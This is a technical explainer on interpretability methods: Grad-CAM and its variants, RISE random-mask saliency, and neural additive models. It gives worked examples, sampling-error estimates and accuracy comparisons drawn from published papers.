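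In a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM. Each cell of map k contributes 1/Z of its value to the map's average, and the linear layer multiplies that average by wₖ, so the score's derivative is wₖ/Z at every cell. The average derivative, which Grad-CAM uses as the map's weight, is therefore also wₖ/Z. This is the CAM weight divided by a constant, which the final rescaling removes. In the fur and wheels example, the Grad-CAM grid before the ReLU is (2, 0, −0.5, −0.5), whose cells add up to the score of 1.

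For other networks, Grad-CAM extends the formula beyond the case in which it is exact. The method makes four assumptions, and only the first is automatically true of a network with pooling:

- One weight suits a whole feature map.
- A cell of the last layer corresponds to the patch of the photograph above it.
- Leaving out evidence against the class does no harm.
- The grid, which is 14 by 14 in VGG, is fine enough to show what matters.

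Some Grad-CAM implementations differ from the original method. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found some that take gradients of the class probability instead of the class score, and others that discard negative gradients before averaging but still use the name Grad-CAM. Using the probability slightly changes what the heatmap explains, because the probability of "cat" also rises when the score for "dog" falls.

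Because step 6 rescales each map, brightness shows only how cells compare within that map. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and dog imperceptibly until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "tiger cat" fell to about 10⁻¹⁶, yet Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a clear, bright map for a class is not evidence that the network predicted that class.

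### One weight for a whole map

Grad-CAM assumes that one weight suits a whole feature map, and a small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a network has a single feature map with two cells, A₁ and A₂, which both contain 1, and its score is 2A₁ − A₂. The derivatives are 2 and −1, so the map's weight is their average, 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives both cells a value of 0.5, even though setting the second one to zero would raise the score from 1 to 2.

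Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, fix this by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

For the two cells this gives (2, −1), which adds up to the score. A ReLU then removes the negative cell from the heatmap.

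The argument for HiResCAM is strongest for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds into a single fully connected layer. That layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, and the score is the sum of each cell times its weight, plus a constant. The derivative of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, so when HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its derivative, it gets the same terms that the network adds up. Grad-CAM averages the weights within each map, so it can scale a map or flip its sign, but it can't strengthen one part of the map and weaken another.

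To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin built versions of two standard networks without the pooling step, because the two methods agree when pooling is present. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds of object they tested. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a model had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and chest wall, while HiResCAM's map for the same model and scan lay over the lungs. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that Grad-CAM even highlights parts of an image that a network cannot use.

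However, HiResCAM's guarantee covers a fairly narrow group of networks. In networks with pooling, it offers no improvement over Grad-CAM at the last layer. In networks with several fully connected layers separated by ReLUs, such as the standard VGG, neither method has a proof. Cells can also saturate, as pixels do, and HiResCAM then assigns them no importance. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied to the input image would be the same as gradient times input. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network for which the explanation is exact.

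### Other ways to choose the weights

Averaging also gives small weights to feature maps that are active in only a few cells, a problem that Grad-CAM++ addresses. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three 80-cell feature maps that respond to different parts or instances of an object. The maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the derivative is 1 in each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patches almost vanish from the heatmap. This could happen in a photograph with one large dog and two small ones. Grad-CAM++ discards negative derivatives and takes a weighted sum of the rest, with the aim of keeping small patches visible.

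The extra weighting seems to do very little. Lerma and Lucas show that the coefficient for each cell equals 1/(2 + t), where t is the sum of the map's activations times the derivative at that cell. On 10,000 photographs, t was usually small, so nearly all the coefficients were close to 1/2. Multiplying everything by 1/2 has no effect after rescaling, which leaves plain Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives removed. Occasionally t came close to −2, which made the coefficient very large in magnitude, in one case below −1 million. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of the formula, including a step that treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations.

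Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the photograph, uses it as a mask and runs the network on the masked photograph. The higher the resulting score, the larger the map's weight. Wang and colleagues were responding partly to saturation and partly to evidence that Grad-CAM's weights were sometimes misleading. Of three maps they compared for one photograph, the one with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when used as a mask. Score-CAM's drawback is that it needs a separate run of the network for every feature map, and VGG's last layer has 512.

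None of this helps with the two-cell example, because any method that gives a feature map a single weight must highlight two cells with equal values equally.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that vary across the map, as HiResCAM does, but smooths them. It arranges the derivatives in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, and HiResCAM keeps every entry. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the table and keeps only those few. If it keeps one pattern, the weights of every feature map have the same spatial profile, scaled up or down. The derivatives determine that profile, whereas Grad-CAM assumes a flat one.

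Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that a single pattern approximates the table at least as well as Grad-CAM's averages do, but HiResCAM uses the table itself, so it has no approximation error. On real images, the strongest pattern captured only 30–35% of the table's total squared size, and the strongest five captured 63–69%. Heatmaps made without the rest were more concentrated on the objects and tumours that people had marked. This is a good reason to use the method for finding tumours, but it doesn't show that the discarded derivatives were irrelevant to the model.

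PCG-CAM, a 2025 method, also looks for the main pattern in the derivatives but then reduces it to one weight per map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that this reduction discards the pattern's spatial information.

### From cells back to the photograph

Laying the heatmap over the photograph assumes that each cell reflects the patch it covers. In VGG, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. But every layer of filters and pooling widens the area that can influence a cell, and by the last convolutional layer that area is 196 by 196 pixels. Something almost anywhere in the picture could in principle have activated a bright cell.

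In Karjauv's experiments, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, predicted the object's class in at least one cell outside the object's bounding box in 34.5% of photographs. After Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 28.7%, so most of those predictions probably came from the surroundings. For Swin, a vision transformer, it fell from 89.2% to 35.8%, so most of its background cells with the right class had apparently picked up information from the object itself. Swin's score can be broken down exactly by cell because the network ends in pooling and a linear layer, but a bright cell over grass may still be a response to a cow elsewhere in the photograph.

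The ReLU in step 5 removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other objects, and their heatmaps located objects better with the ReLU than without it. The omission is a bigger problem when the goal is to explain a score. The "cat" grid (8, 0, −2, −2) becomes (8, 0, 0, 0), which averages 2 when the score was only 1, and a reader can't tell that the wheels counted against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that flips the sign of the derivatives to show which regions would make the network more confident if removed. Showing both maps would reveal evidence for and against the class, although cancellation between feature maps within a cell would remain hidden.

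The grid also limits how small a detail the heatmap can show. Selvaraju and colleagues found that it missed the thin frames of bicycles. The brightest point of an enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell. An object narrower than a cell may not contain a centre, in which case the brightest point falls outside it. As a rule of thumb, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object needs to cover about four cells for the last layer to suffice. In their tests, adding a finer layer stopped helping at between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. A tumour that takes up 2% of a scan covers about one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and about four cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

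An earlier layer has a finer grid, but its filters respond to simpler patterns. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved Grad-CAM towards the input in VGG and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" located the cat less and less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between neighbouring layers of the same grid size and much more where the grid size changed. Maps from the earlier groups of layers no longer located the right animal. Averaging the gradients may be part of the reason, because a filter for edges responds to both the cat and the sofa in a photograph, and a single weight can't separate them. Methods that combine layers therefore often weight each cell separately. SVD-Fusion CAM, for example, makes one map from the last layer and another from a layer with a finer grid, then adds them.

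Guided Grad-CAM maps look much sharper than any of these. The method enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM supplies the location, and guided backpropagation supplies all the fine detail. In the photograph of the cat and dog, the combined map shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears but leaves out the dog. Guided Grad-CAM also fails the same test with random weights, so the visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them.

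### Adapting Grad-CAM to vision transformers

A standard vision transformer represents each patch of the photograph as a token, a list of several hundred numbers. With 16-pixel patches, the photograph becomes 196 tokens. An additional class token collects information from the patches through attention, and the final classifier uses only this token. Anyone who applies Grad-CAM to this model has to choose a substitute for feature maps.

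One approach makes each feature map by taking the number at the same position in every patch token and arranging these numbers in a 14 by 14 grid. At the end of the network, the score depends only on the class token, so its derivative with respect to every patch token is zero and the heatmap is blank. Users can avoid this by taking the tokens from an earlier point in the network, or by computing the weights from the class token's derivatives and applying them to the patch tokens. The second option always produces a heatmap, but the derivation from CAM doesn't support it, because the weights describe how the score responds to the class token, not the patch tokens. Other adaptations use the attention weights between the class token and each patch as the feature maps.

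Wall and colleagues tried many of these options on one transformer and one photograph of a terrier. They varied the layer, the point within the layer and the source of the weights, and counted well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM. Some heatmaps covered the dog, some covered its surroundings and some looked almost like negatives of others. The middle layers often produced more convincing maps than the last layer. A researcher who tries several versions and publishes the best-looking map is selecting for plausibility, perhaps without realising it.

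Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues examined, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a software library. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did, and these relied on 13 different methods. Most of the papers used the heatmaps only as illustrations, but 23 used them as part of a larger system, for example to suggest an object's outline. In those systems, an unreported choice of layer can change the results as well as the heatmap.

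Some models that combine images with text have cross-attention layers, in which each word draws on the image patches. Grad-CAM can produce a separate heatmap for each word in these models. Wall and colleagues found that these maps varied considerably with both the word and the layer. The score being explained is often a measure of how well the whole caption matches the image. A bright patch then shows support for that match, even in the map for a single word such as "dog".

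## RISE: averaging scores over random masks

RISE uses only the model's scores for thousands of randomly masked copies of the photograph, so unlike Grad-CAM, it does not require choosing a layer.

### From a definition to a weighted average

A mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, that multiplies the image. The idea is easiest to follow with masks made only of ones and zeros, so that every pixel is either visible or hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel i as the expected score over all random masks in which that pixel is visible:

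S(i) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1]

Here x is the image, M is a random mask, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and f is the model's score.

The definition seems to call for a separate experiment for every pixel, but one set of masks can serve them all. Among the masks that show pixel i, a particular mask m has probability mᵢP(m)/p, where p is the probability that the pixel is visible. The factor mᵢ is zero for any mask that hides the pixel, so those masks drop out. The expected score is therefore

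S(i) = (1/p) Σₘ f(x ⊙ m) mᵢ P(m)

The sum covers every possible mask, which is far too many to try. RISE draws N masks at random instead:

S(i) ≈ (1/(Np)) Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖ(i)

In practice, the user runs the model on N masked copies of the photograph, multiplies each mask by the score for its copy, adds up the results and divides by Np to get the map. A mask with a high score brightens the map everywhere it left the photograph visible.

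The score can be any number the model returns. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to a captioning model, which gives a probability for each possible next word. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made one map for "horse" and another for "carriage".

### How RISE makes its masks

Hiding each pixel independently would scatter isolated dark dots over the photograph, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in a model's score. They add that there would be so many possible masks that a good estimate would need more samples. Hiding a single pixel also rarely changes the score enough to stand out from sampling noise.

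To make each mask, RISE starts with a 7 by 7 grid and gives each cell a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it enlarges the grid to 256 by 256, interpolating between cells so that visible areas fade into hidden ones. It then cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. This shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels, the width of one cell, so the borders between cells fall in different places each time. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

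After the enlargement, many pixels are only partly dimmed, and the formula counts them in proportion to how visible they are, so the map only approximates the expected score given that a pixel is visible. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that RISE applies its masks after the usual subtraction of an average colour, so hidden areas take on that colour rather than black.

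### An example with three regions

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and each is independently visible with probability 1/2. The score is 1 if both A and B are visible and 0 otherwise, so C is irrelevant. When A is visible, B is also visible half the time, so A has an importance of 1/2, and so does B. When C is visible, A and B are both visible a quarter of the time, so C has an importance of 1/4.

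Now suppose either A or B is enough for a score of 1. The score is 1 whenever A is visible, so A has an importance of 1, and so does B. C has an importance of 3/4, because at least one of A and B is visible 3/4 of the time.

In both cases the irrelevant region has a RISE value well above zero, and its value in the second case is higher than those of the essential regions in the first. A single RISE value therefore means little, and only the differences within a map are informative. Even these differences can mislead, because A and B exceed C by exactly 1/4 in both cases, which makes the two heatmaps look the same after rescaling. Yet hiding A from the full image eliminates the score in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

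Redundant evidence also shrinks the differences between regions' scores. If A alone determined the model's output, A would get 1 and the other regions 1/2. If any one of five regions were enough, each of the five would get 1, but an irrelevant region would get 31/32. A photograph of a large flock of sheep might come close to this, because covering any one animal leaves plenty of others visible.

Subtracting a region's average score when hidden from its average score when visible gives irrelevant regions a value of zero. In the first case, C gets 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 and A gets 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. In the second, C gets 3/4 − 3/4 = 0 and A gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The same masks supply both averages, so the correction needs no extra runs of the model. With on-off regions and exact averages, it also leaves the order of the regions unchanged, because the original importance is the overall average score plus a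 fixed fraction of the corrected value (one half when p is one half). The correction makes the numbers easier to interpret, but the rescaled heatmap stays the same and redundant evidence is no easier to see.

### Sampling error and cost

With 4,000 on-off masks, each pixel is visible in about 2,000. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of a pixel's average score is at most 0.5/√2000, or about 0.011. With 8,000 masks, the limit is about 0.008. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

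The standard error of the difference between two regions is also at most 0.011, because masks that show both regions affect both averages equally. A difference below about 0.02, which is two standard errors, could therefore be chance. Since an uncorrected RISE map shows only half of a region's effect, chance variation can hide a region that raises the score by up to 0.04 on average. The error is smaller when the scores vary less.

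The published formula adds some avoidable noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, while the actual number varies. With 4,000 on-off masks, a model that always returned a score of 1 would get an uneven map, with a standard error of 0.016. Dividing by the actual number would remove this unevenness.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some maps have noisy backgrounds, especially when objects differ in size. Their average benchmark scores barely changed across three runs, but averages over many images can hide instability in individual maps. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, four times the number recommended for ResNet-50. The three maps matched for only 389 photographs. The exact count depends on a similarity threshold that they chose from the distribution of differences and checked by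 eye.

Other tests also suggest that the usual number of masks is low. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) compared RISE's ranking of regions after 7,000 runs of a classifier with its ranking after 10,000 and found an average correlation of only 0.73. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains weather models, the correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024, though the test covered only nine cases.

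RISE takes longer with more masks. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, it took 13.2 seconds per photograph with 8,000 masks, while Grad-CAM took 0.015 seconds. A user can check how stable a map is by making it twice with different masks.

### Are masked images fair questions?

RISE assumes that a classifier's score for a half-hidden photograph reflects the visible half. This assumption can fail because the classifier may have seen no such images in training and may respond to the hidden areas. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an example in which convolutional networks chose the wrong class no matter which small part of the image was removed. Their predictions seemed to depend more on the mask's pattern than on the rest of the image.

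*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that blanking out random 16-pixel squares reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blanking out the most important regions first. Lost content alone does not easily explain this, since random squares should remove less of the content that matters. The extra edges created by many scattered squares may also contribute. Training with grey patches greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

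The problem is probably smaller for RISE than in these experiments, because its masks have larger cells and soft edges. If hiding areas lowers the score by the same amount wherever they fall, the drop also cancels out when the user compares regions. The serious distortions come from hidden areas that affect the model differently in different places. Innani and colleagues warn of this in pathology, where a blank patch doesn't look like real tissue and can distort the map.

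The maps also depend on what fills the masked areas. Brunke and colleagues kept only images whose maps were stable between runs, and found that the maps still changed when they replaced the average colour with black, grey, white or a blurred copy of the photograph. For one photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill-in and the feet with another.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes RISE+, a variant that also weights each masked image by how normal it looks, so the strangest images count for less. This can help only if some of the masked images look reasonably normal.

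### Choosing the grid and the share to hide

RISE also depends on how the size of the grid cells compares with the size of the evidence. A detail much smaller than a 32-pixel cell shares that cell with its surroundings, so the map spreads the credit over an area about as wide as the cell. A large object that fills nine cells is completely visible in only 1 of 512 masks, or about 8 of 4,000. This doesn't matter if the model can recognise the object from a part, but evidence that depends on the whole shape will hardly show up in the map.

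*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) notes that the maps change with the density of the grid, the share of cells left visible and the number of masks, all of which users can set. Brunke and colleagues criticise the original paper for not explaining its choices. In their photographs of dogs, a finer grid produced more distinct peaks over individual animals, but it made repeated runs agree better for one photograph and worse for another.

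The best share of the image to hide depends on whether the model needs all the relevant regions or only one of them. If either of two regions is enough, lowering the probability of visibility from 0.5 to 0.1 increases their lead in score over an irrelevant region from 0.25 to 0.81, because when one is visible, the other is now usually hidden. If the model needs both regions, the same change shrinks their lead from 0.25 to 0.09. Brunke and colleagues found that the maps for one goldfish photograph never settled at 0.5 but did at 0.1, which would fit a model that needs only one of several regions. The user doesn't know in advance which case applies to a photograph, so it makes sense to try more than one setting.

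### RISE among the methods that remove features

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including RISE, LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. RISE sets features to zero, measures the prediction and reports, for each feature, the average prediction when that feature is visible. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, differs from RISE only in the summary, which is the prediction for the full image minus the prediction with the region covered.

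The three-region example shows how much the summary matters:

| Method | A, B, C when the model needs both A and B | A, B, C when either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 1, 3/4 |
| RISE minus the average when hidden | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley averaging | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Of the four methods, only occlusion clearly separates the two cases, but it assigns no importance to either region when either one alone is enough for the prediction.

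The corrected version of RISE is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists developed to measure power in voting. LIME would produce the same numbers if it weighted all masked images equally and did not penalise large coefficients. The Banzhaf value matches Shapley averaging here, but it lacks completeness. If the model needed three regions at once, each would get 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while Shapley averaging would give each 1/3, for a total of 1.

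Covert and colleagues compared combinations of these choices on a model that predicts income from census data. RISE's summary gave results unlike all the others, but the comparison used raw numbers, so RISE's non-zero values for irrelevant features counted as disagreement. The result doesn't show that RISE ranks features differently.

They would also change how RISE removes features. Setting features to zero can create combinations that never occur, so they argue for averaging the model's output over values of the hidden features that are likely given the visible ones. This can mislead anyone who wants to know what the model computes, because a feature can then look important even if the model ignores it.

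### Variants that sample differently

Fel and colleagues replace RISE's average with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the score comes from each region. Each mask divides the photograph into an 11 by 11 grid and dims each cell by a varying amount. They draw two sets of 32 masks that cover the range of possibilities more evenly than random draws would. For each of the 121 cells, they copy that cell's values from the second set into the first and record how much the scores change. This takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs of the model, about half as many as RISE, and 6.4 seconds per photograph.

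A region that never affects the score gets zero. The method can also separate a region's individual effect from its effect in combination with others. In both three-region cases with on-off masks, A accounts for 1/3 of the variation individually and 2/3 when combinations are included, which shows that A and B interact. But variation has no direction, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. A signed version hides each region separately to see whether the score rises or falls, although the score may barely change if other regions provide the same evidence.

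RISE also has to be adapted for object detectors, because they return a list of labelled boxes rather than one score per class. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) says that D-RISE scores how closely a detection on the masked image matches the original detection in both class and position.

Vision transformers accept any number of tokens, so image patches can be removed instead of greyed out. Englebert (2023), in *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling*, drops tokens after the model has recorded each patch's position, so the remaining patches keep their places. Using fewer tokens also makes each run faster. The model may still be unused to incomplete images, but grey patches no longer affect its output. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes tokens one by one, each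 time choosing the token whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. Neither method works on convolutional networks, and both need more access to the model than RISE does. Englebert's method builds its masks from the network's activations, according to the *Transformer Input Sampling* repository.

### When only the outputs are available

Some users have no such access. Fel and colleagues mention companies that use other firms' networks through web services or specialised hardware. Brunke and colleagues, who worked at Volkswagen, give the example of carmakers checking models from their suppliers. RISE works in these settings if the user can submit thousands of altered images for each explanation, which may be slow or expensive on a paid service.

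RISE can work even if the model returns only a label. The user records 1 for the class in question and 0 for any other, and the map then shows how often the model chose that class while each pixel was visible. This discards changes in confidence that don't change the label, so a region that causes only such changes scores no higher than an irrelevant one.

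## Neural additive models: one small network per feature

A neural additive model makes the predictions itself, unlike the three post hoc methods. It adds up a few numbers that a person can read off a set of plots.

### From weights to curves

A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so an extra year of credit history counts the same whether it is the second or the thirtieth. The shape functions of a generalised additive model can rise, level off or fall:

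g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for an input with features x₁ to xₙ, β is a constant and each f is the shape function for one feature. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the features' contributions can be added. A house price needs no conversion, but a probability p must stay between 0 and 1, and a sum can fall outside that range. For yes/no outcomes g is therefore usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and is 0 when p is 50%.

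Statisticians traditionally fitted the shape functions with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. Splines can smooth away real jumps in the data. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, can capture these jumps, but Agarwal and colleagues say that an accurate boosted-tree model needs millions of trees per feature. They instead use a separate neural network for each shape function, which takes one feature and returns one number. Each network has either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units or a single layer of 1,024 units of a new type. All the networks train together because the training error depends on their sum.

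### Training the networks

Ordinary networks also tend to smooth over jumps. To demonstrate this, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced inputs, gave each a random probability of "yes" between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes/no labels for each. The best-fitting curve jumps up or down at almost every point. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network with 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve.

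Their new type of unit, the exponential unit, computes

h(x) = f(eʷ(x − b))

where w and b are learned and f is a ReLU capped at a maximum, such as 1. The slope is eʷ, so a small change in w makes a large difference. At w = 4 the slope is about 55, and the output climbs from 0 to 1 while x increases by only 0.018. At w = 5 the slope is about 148. An ordinary unit would have to move its weight all the way from 55 to 148 to achieve the same change. The cap limits each unit's effect to a narrow range of inputs, so it can create a jump in one place without disturbing the rest of the curve much.

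Networks of exponential units fitted the random probabilities far better, but that test rewards memorising noise. Realistic curves are mostly smooth with a few jumps, so the training procedure also includes several restraints:

- Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, which makes the final curve smoother.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- An output penalty adds the average squared value of the curves to the training error, so a feature's contribution stays near zero unless the data support a larger one.
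- Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks at random. If two features carry similar information, this encourages the model to spread the credit between them instead of relying on one.

When Agarwal and colleagues tuned the settings on five datasets, exponential units performed best on only two, those on intensive-care deaths and card fraud. Even on the intensive-care data, ordinary units gave smoother curves and about the same accuracy. The tuning also set feature dropout to zero on every dataset except the one on reoffending.

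They then trained 20 models on different random splits of the training data and averaged the predictions. Their plots show each model's curve as a thin line over shading that marks where the data are dense. The lines often spread apart where there are few examples.

The last step is to centre each curve by subtracting its average and adding that average to the model's constant term, which keeps the predictions the same. This fixes the heights of the curves. The training error can't determine them, because adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another would leave every prediction unchanged.

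### A credit decision worked by hand

Suppose a lender has a model with three features that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each plot and reads off the height of the curve:

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +1.4 |
| Revolving credit in use | 45% | −0.9 |
| Average age of accounts | 12 years | +0.4 |
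| Instalment loans still owed | 68% | −0.3 |
| Sum | | +0.6 |

To convert the sum to a probability, the lender computes 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁶), which is about 65%. The constant alone would give 80%, so this applicant's record lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 15 percentage points, mainly because of the heavy use of revolving credit.

The contributions add up in log-odds, but not in percentage points. If this applicant's use of revolving credit had contributed 0 instead of −0.9, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 82%, so the feature lowers the probability by 17 points. For a stronger applicant whose other terms add up to 4, the same −0.9 lowers the probability from 98.2% to 95.7%, or only 2.5 points. A curve therefore shows whether a feature raises or lowers the probability, but not by how many points.

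### Why the curves are exact

The table shows the numbers the model adds up, so the explanation involves no approximation, unlike RISE's sampled masks or the finite steps of Integrated Gradients. Averaging the outputs of 20 models keeps the explanation exact if it happens before the conversion to a probability, because the average of the models' sums equals the sum of their averaged curves. Averaging the probabilities instead would make the plotted curves slightly inexact.

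Additivity also removes some of the disagreement between attribution methods. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to one feature doesn't depend on the others, so Integrated Gradients gives feature i exactly fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), the height of its curve at the input minus the height at the baseline. Shapley averaging gives the same answer, because the order in which the features switch to their input values doesn't change any feature's contribution.

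Because the curves are the model, editing them also changes it. In a model of reoffending, Agarwal and colleagues found that the curve for race assigned higher risk to Black defendants than to white or Asian ones. Setting that curve to zero removes its contribution from every prediction, whereas erasing part of a Grad-CAM heatmap would leave the classifier unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues recommend including race during training and removing its curve afterwards, because the effect may shift to correlated features if race is left out of training.

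The curves are exact only in describing how the model calculates a prediction from the features. A curve can still mislead if features are correlated, if the model leaves out an interaction, or if another training run would have produced a different curve.

### Accuracy in 2020 and since

Agarwal and colleagues compared their model with a linear or logistic model, an unrestricted neural network and two kinds of boosted trees. The boosted trees were the explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, and XGBoost, which can combine features freely.

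| Dataset and measure | Linear or logistic | Neural additive | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths (AUC, higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.832 |
| Card fraud (AUC, higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.492 |
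| FICO credit scores (error, lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.512 | 3.345 | 3.324 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The neural additive model closed about 70% of the gap between the linear model and the unrestricted network on house prices, and 84% on credit scores. The models differed little on the fraud data, where even logistic regression had an AUC of 0.975.

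The two additive models were about equally accurate, so the main reason to use networks is their flexibility. For example, one neural additive model can predict several related outcomes and share curves between them. In an artificial test with six related tasks, sharing reduced the average error by 34%. On the reoffending data, treating men and women as separate tasks raised the AUC only from 0.737 to 0.739.

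More recent comparisons suggest that how much accuracy a model loses by being additive depends on the data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data. Neural networks tended to outperform generalised additive models on larger datasets and those with more features, but their advantage had narrowed over time. Many of the studies did not fully describe their data or networks, which makes it harder to explain why the results differed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 24 datasets. XGBoost beat the explainable boosting machine on 12 of the 14 where the task was to predict a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 where it was to predict a class. The study also included neural additive models, but it trained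 them for just 10 passes through the data, compared with up to 1,000 in the original paper, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate they can be.

A neural additive model can also perform worse than other models for reasons unrelated to additivity. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.910 for the neural additive model on income data, against 0.928 for XGBoost. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.927 with the same additive form, so nearly all of the gap probably came from how the networks fitted the curves.

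### Adding pairs of features

A sum of single-feature curves cannot capture effects that depend on a combination of features, such as the effect of location on house prices. The longitude curve in Agarwal and colleagues' house-price model jumps near 118.5°W, the longitude of Los Angeles. Parts of the Sierra Nevada at the same longitude get the same increase. The latitude curve can offset it, but only by applying the same correction to every other place at that latitude.

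A pairwise term, such as f(latitude, longitude), can assign a value to each location. In a neural additive model, each pairwise term is an additional network with two inputs, and its output is drawn as a heatmap. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) found that pairwise terms cut a neural additive model's error on house prices from 0.572 to 0.492, below the 0.501 of their unrestricted network. On a dataset of forest types, pairwise terms raised accuracy from 73.6% to 88.7%, compared with 96.9% for the unrestricted network. A related model with three-feature terms reached 96.3%, but Radenovic and colleagues don't consider such terms interpretable because they are hard to draw.

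The gain can be even larger for other additive models. In *BAM* (Koike, 2026), pairwise terms cut the explainable boosting machine's error on bike rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a spline model with pairwise terms on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting classes. The paper also tested the model on a connected region of the data withheld during training. Its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree model, on 18 of 22 datasets. Additive models can therefore compete with the best, but single-feature curves alone did less well in these trials.

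Pairwise terms make the model harder to read. The 24 features in the FICO data form 276 possible pairs, so most methods select only a few of them. Each value in a heatmap belongs to two features jointly, so the model no longer gives each feature a single contribution. In one bike-rental model, the effect of the hour is spread over a curve and seven heatmaps.

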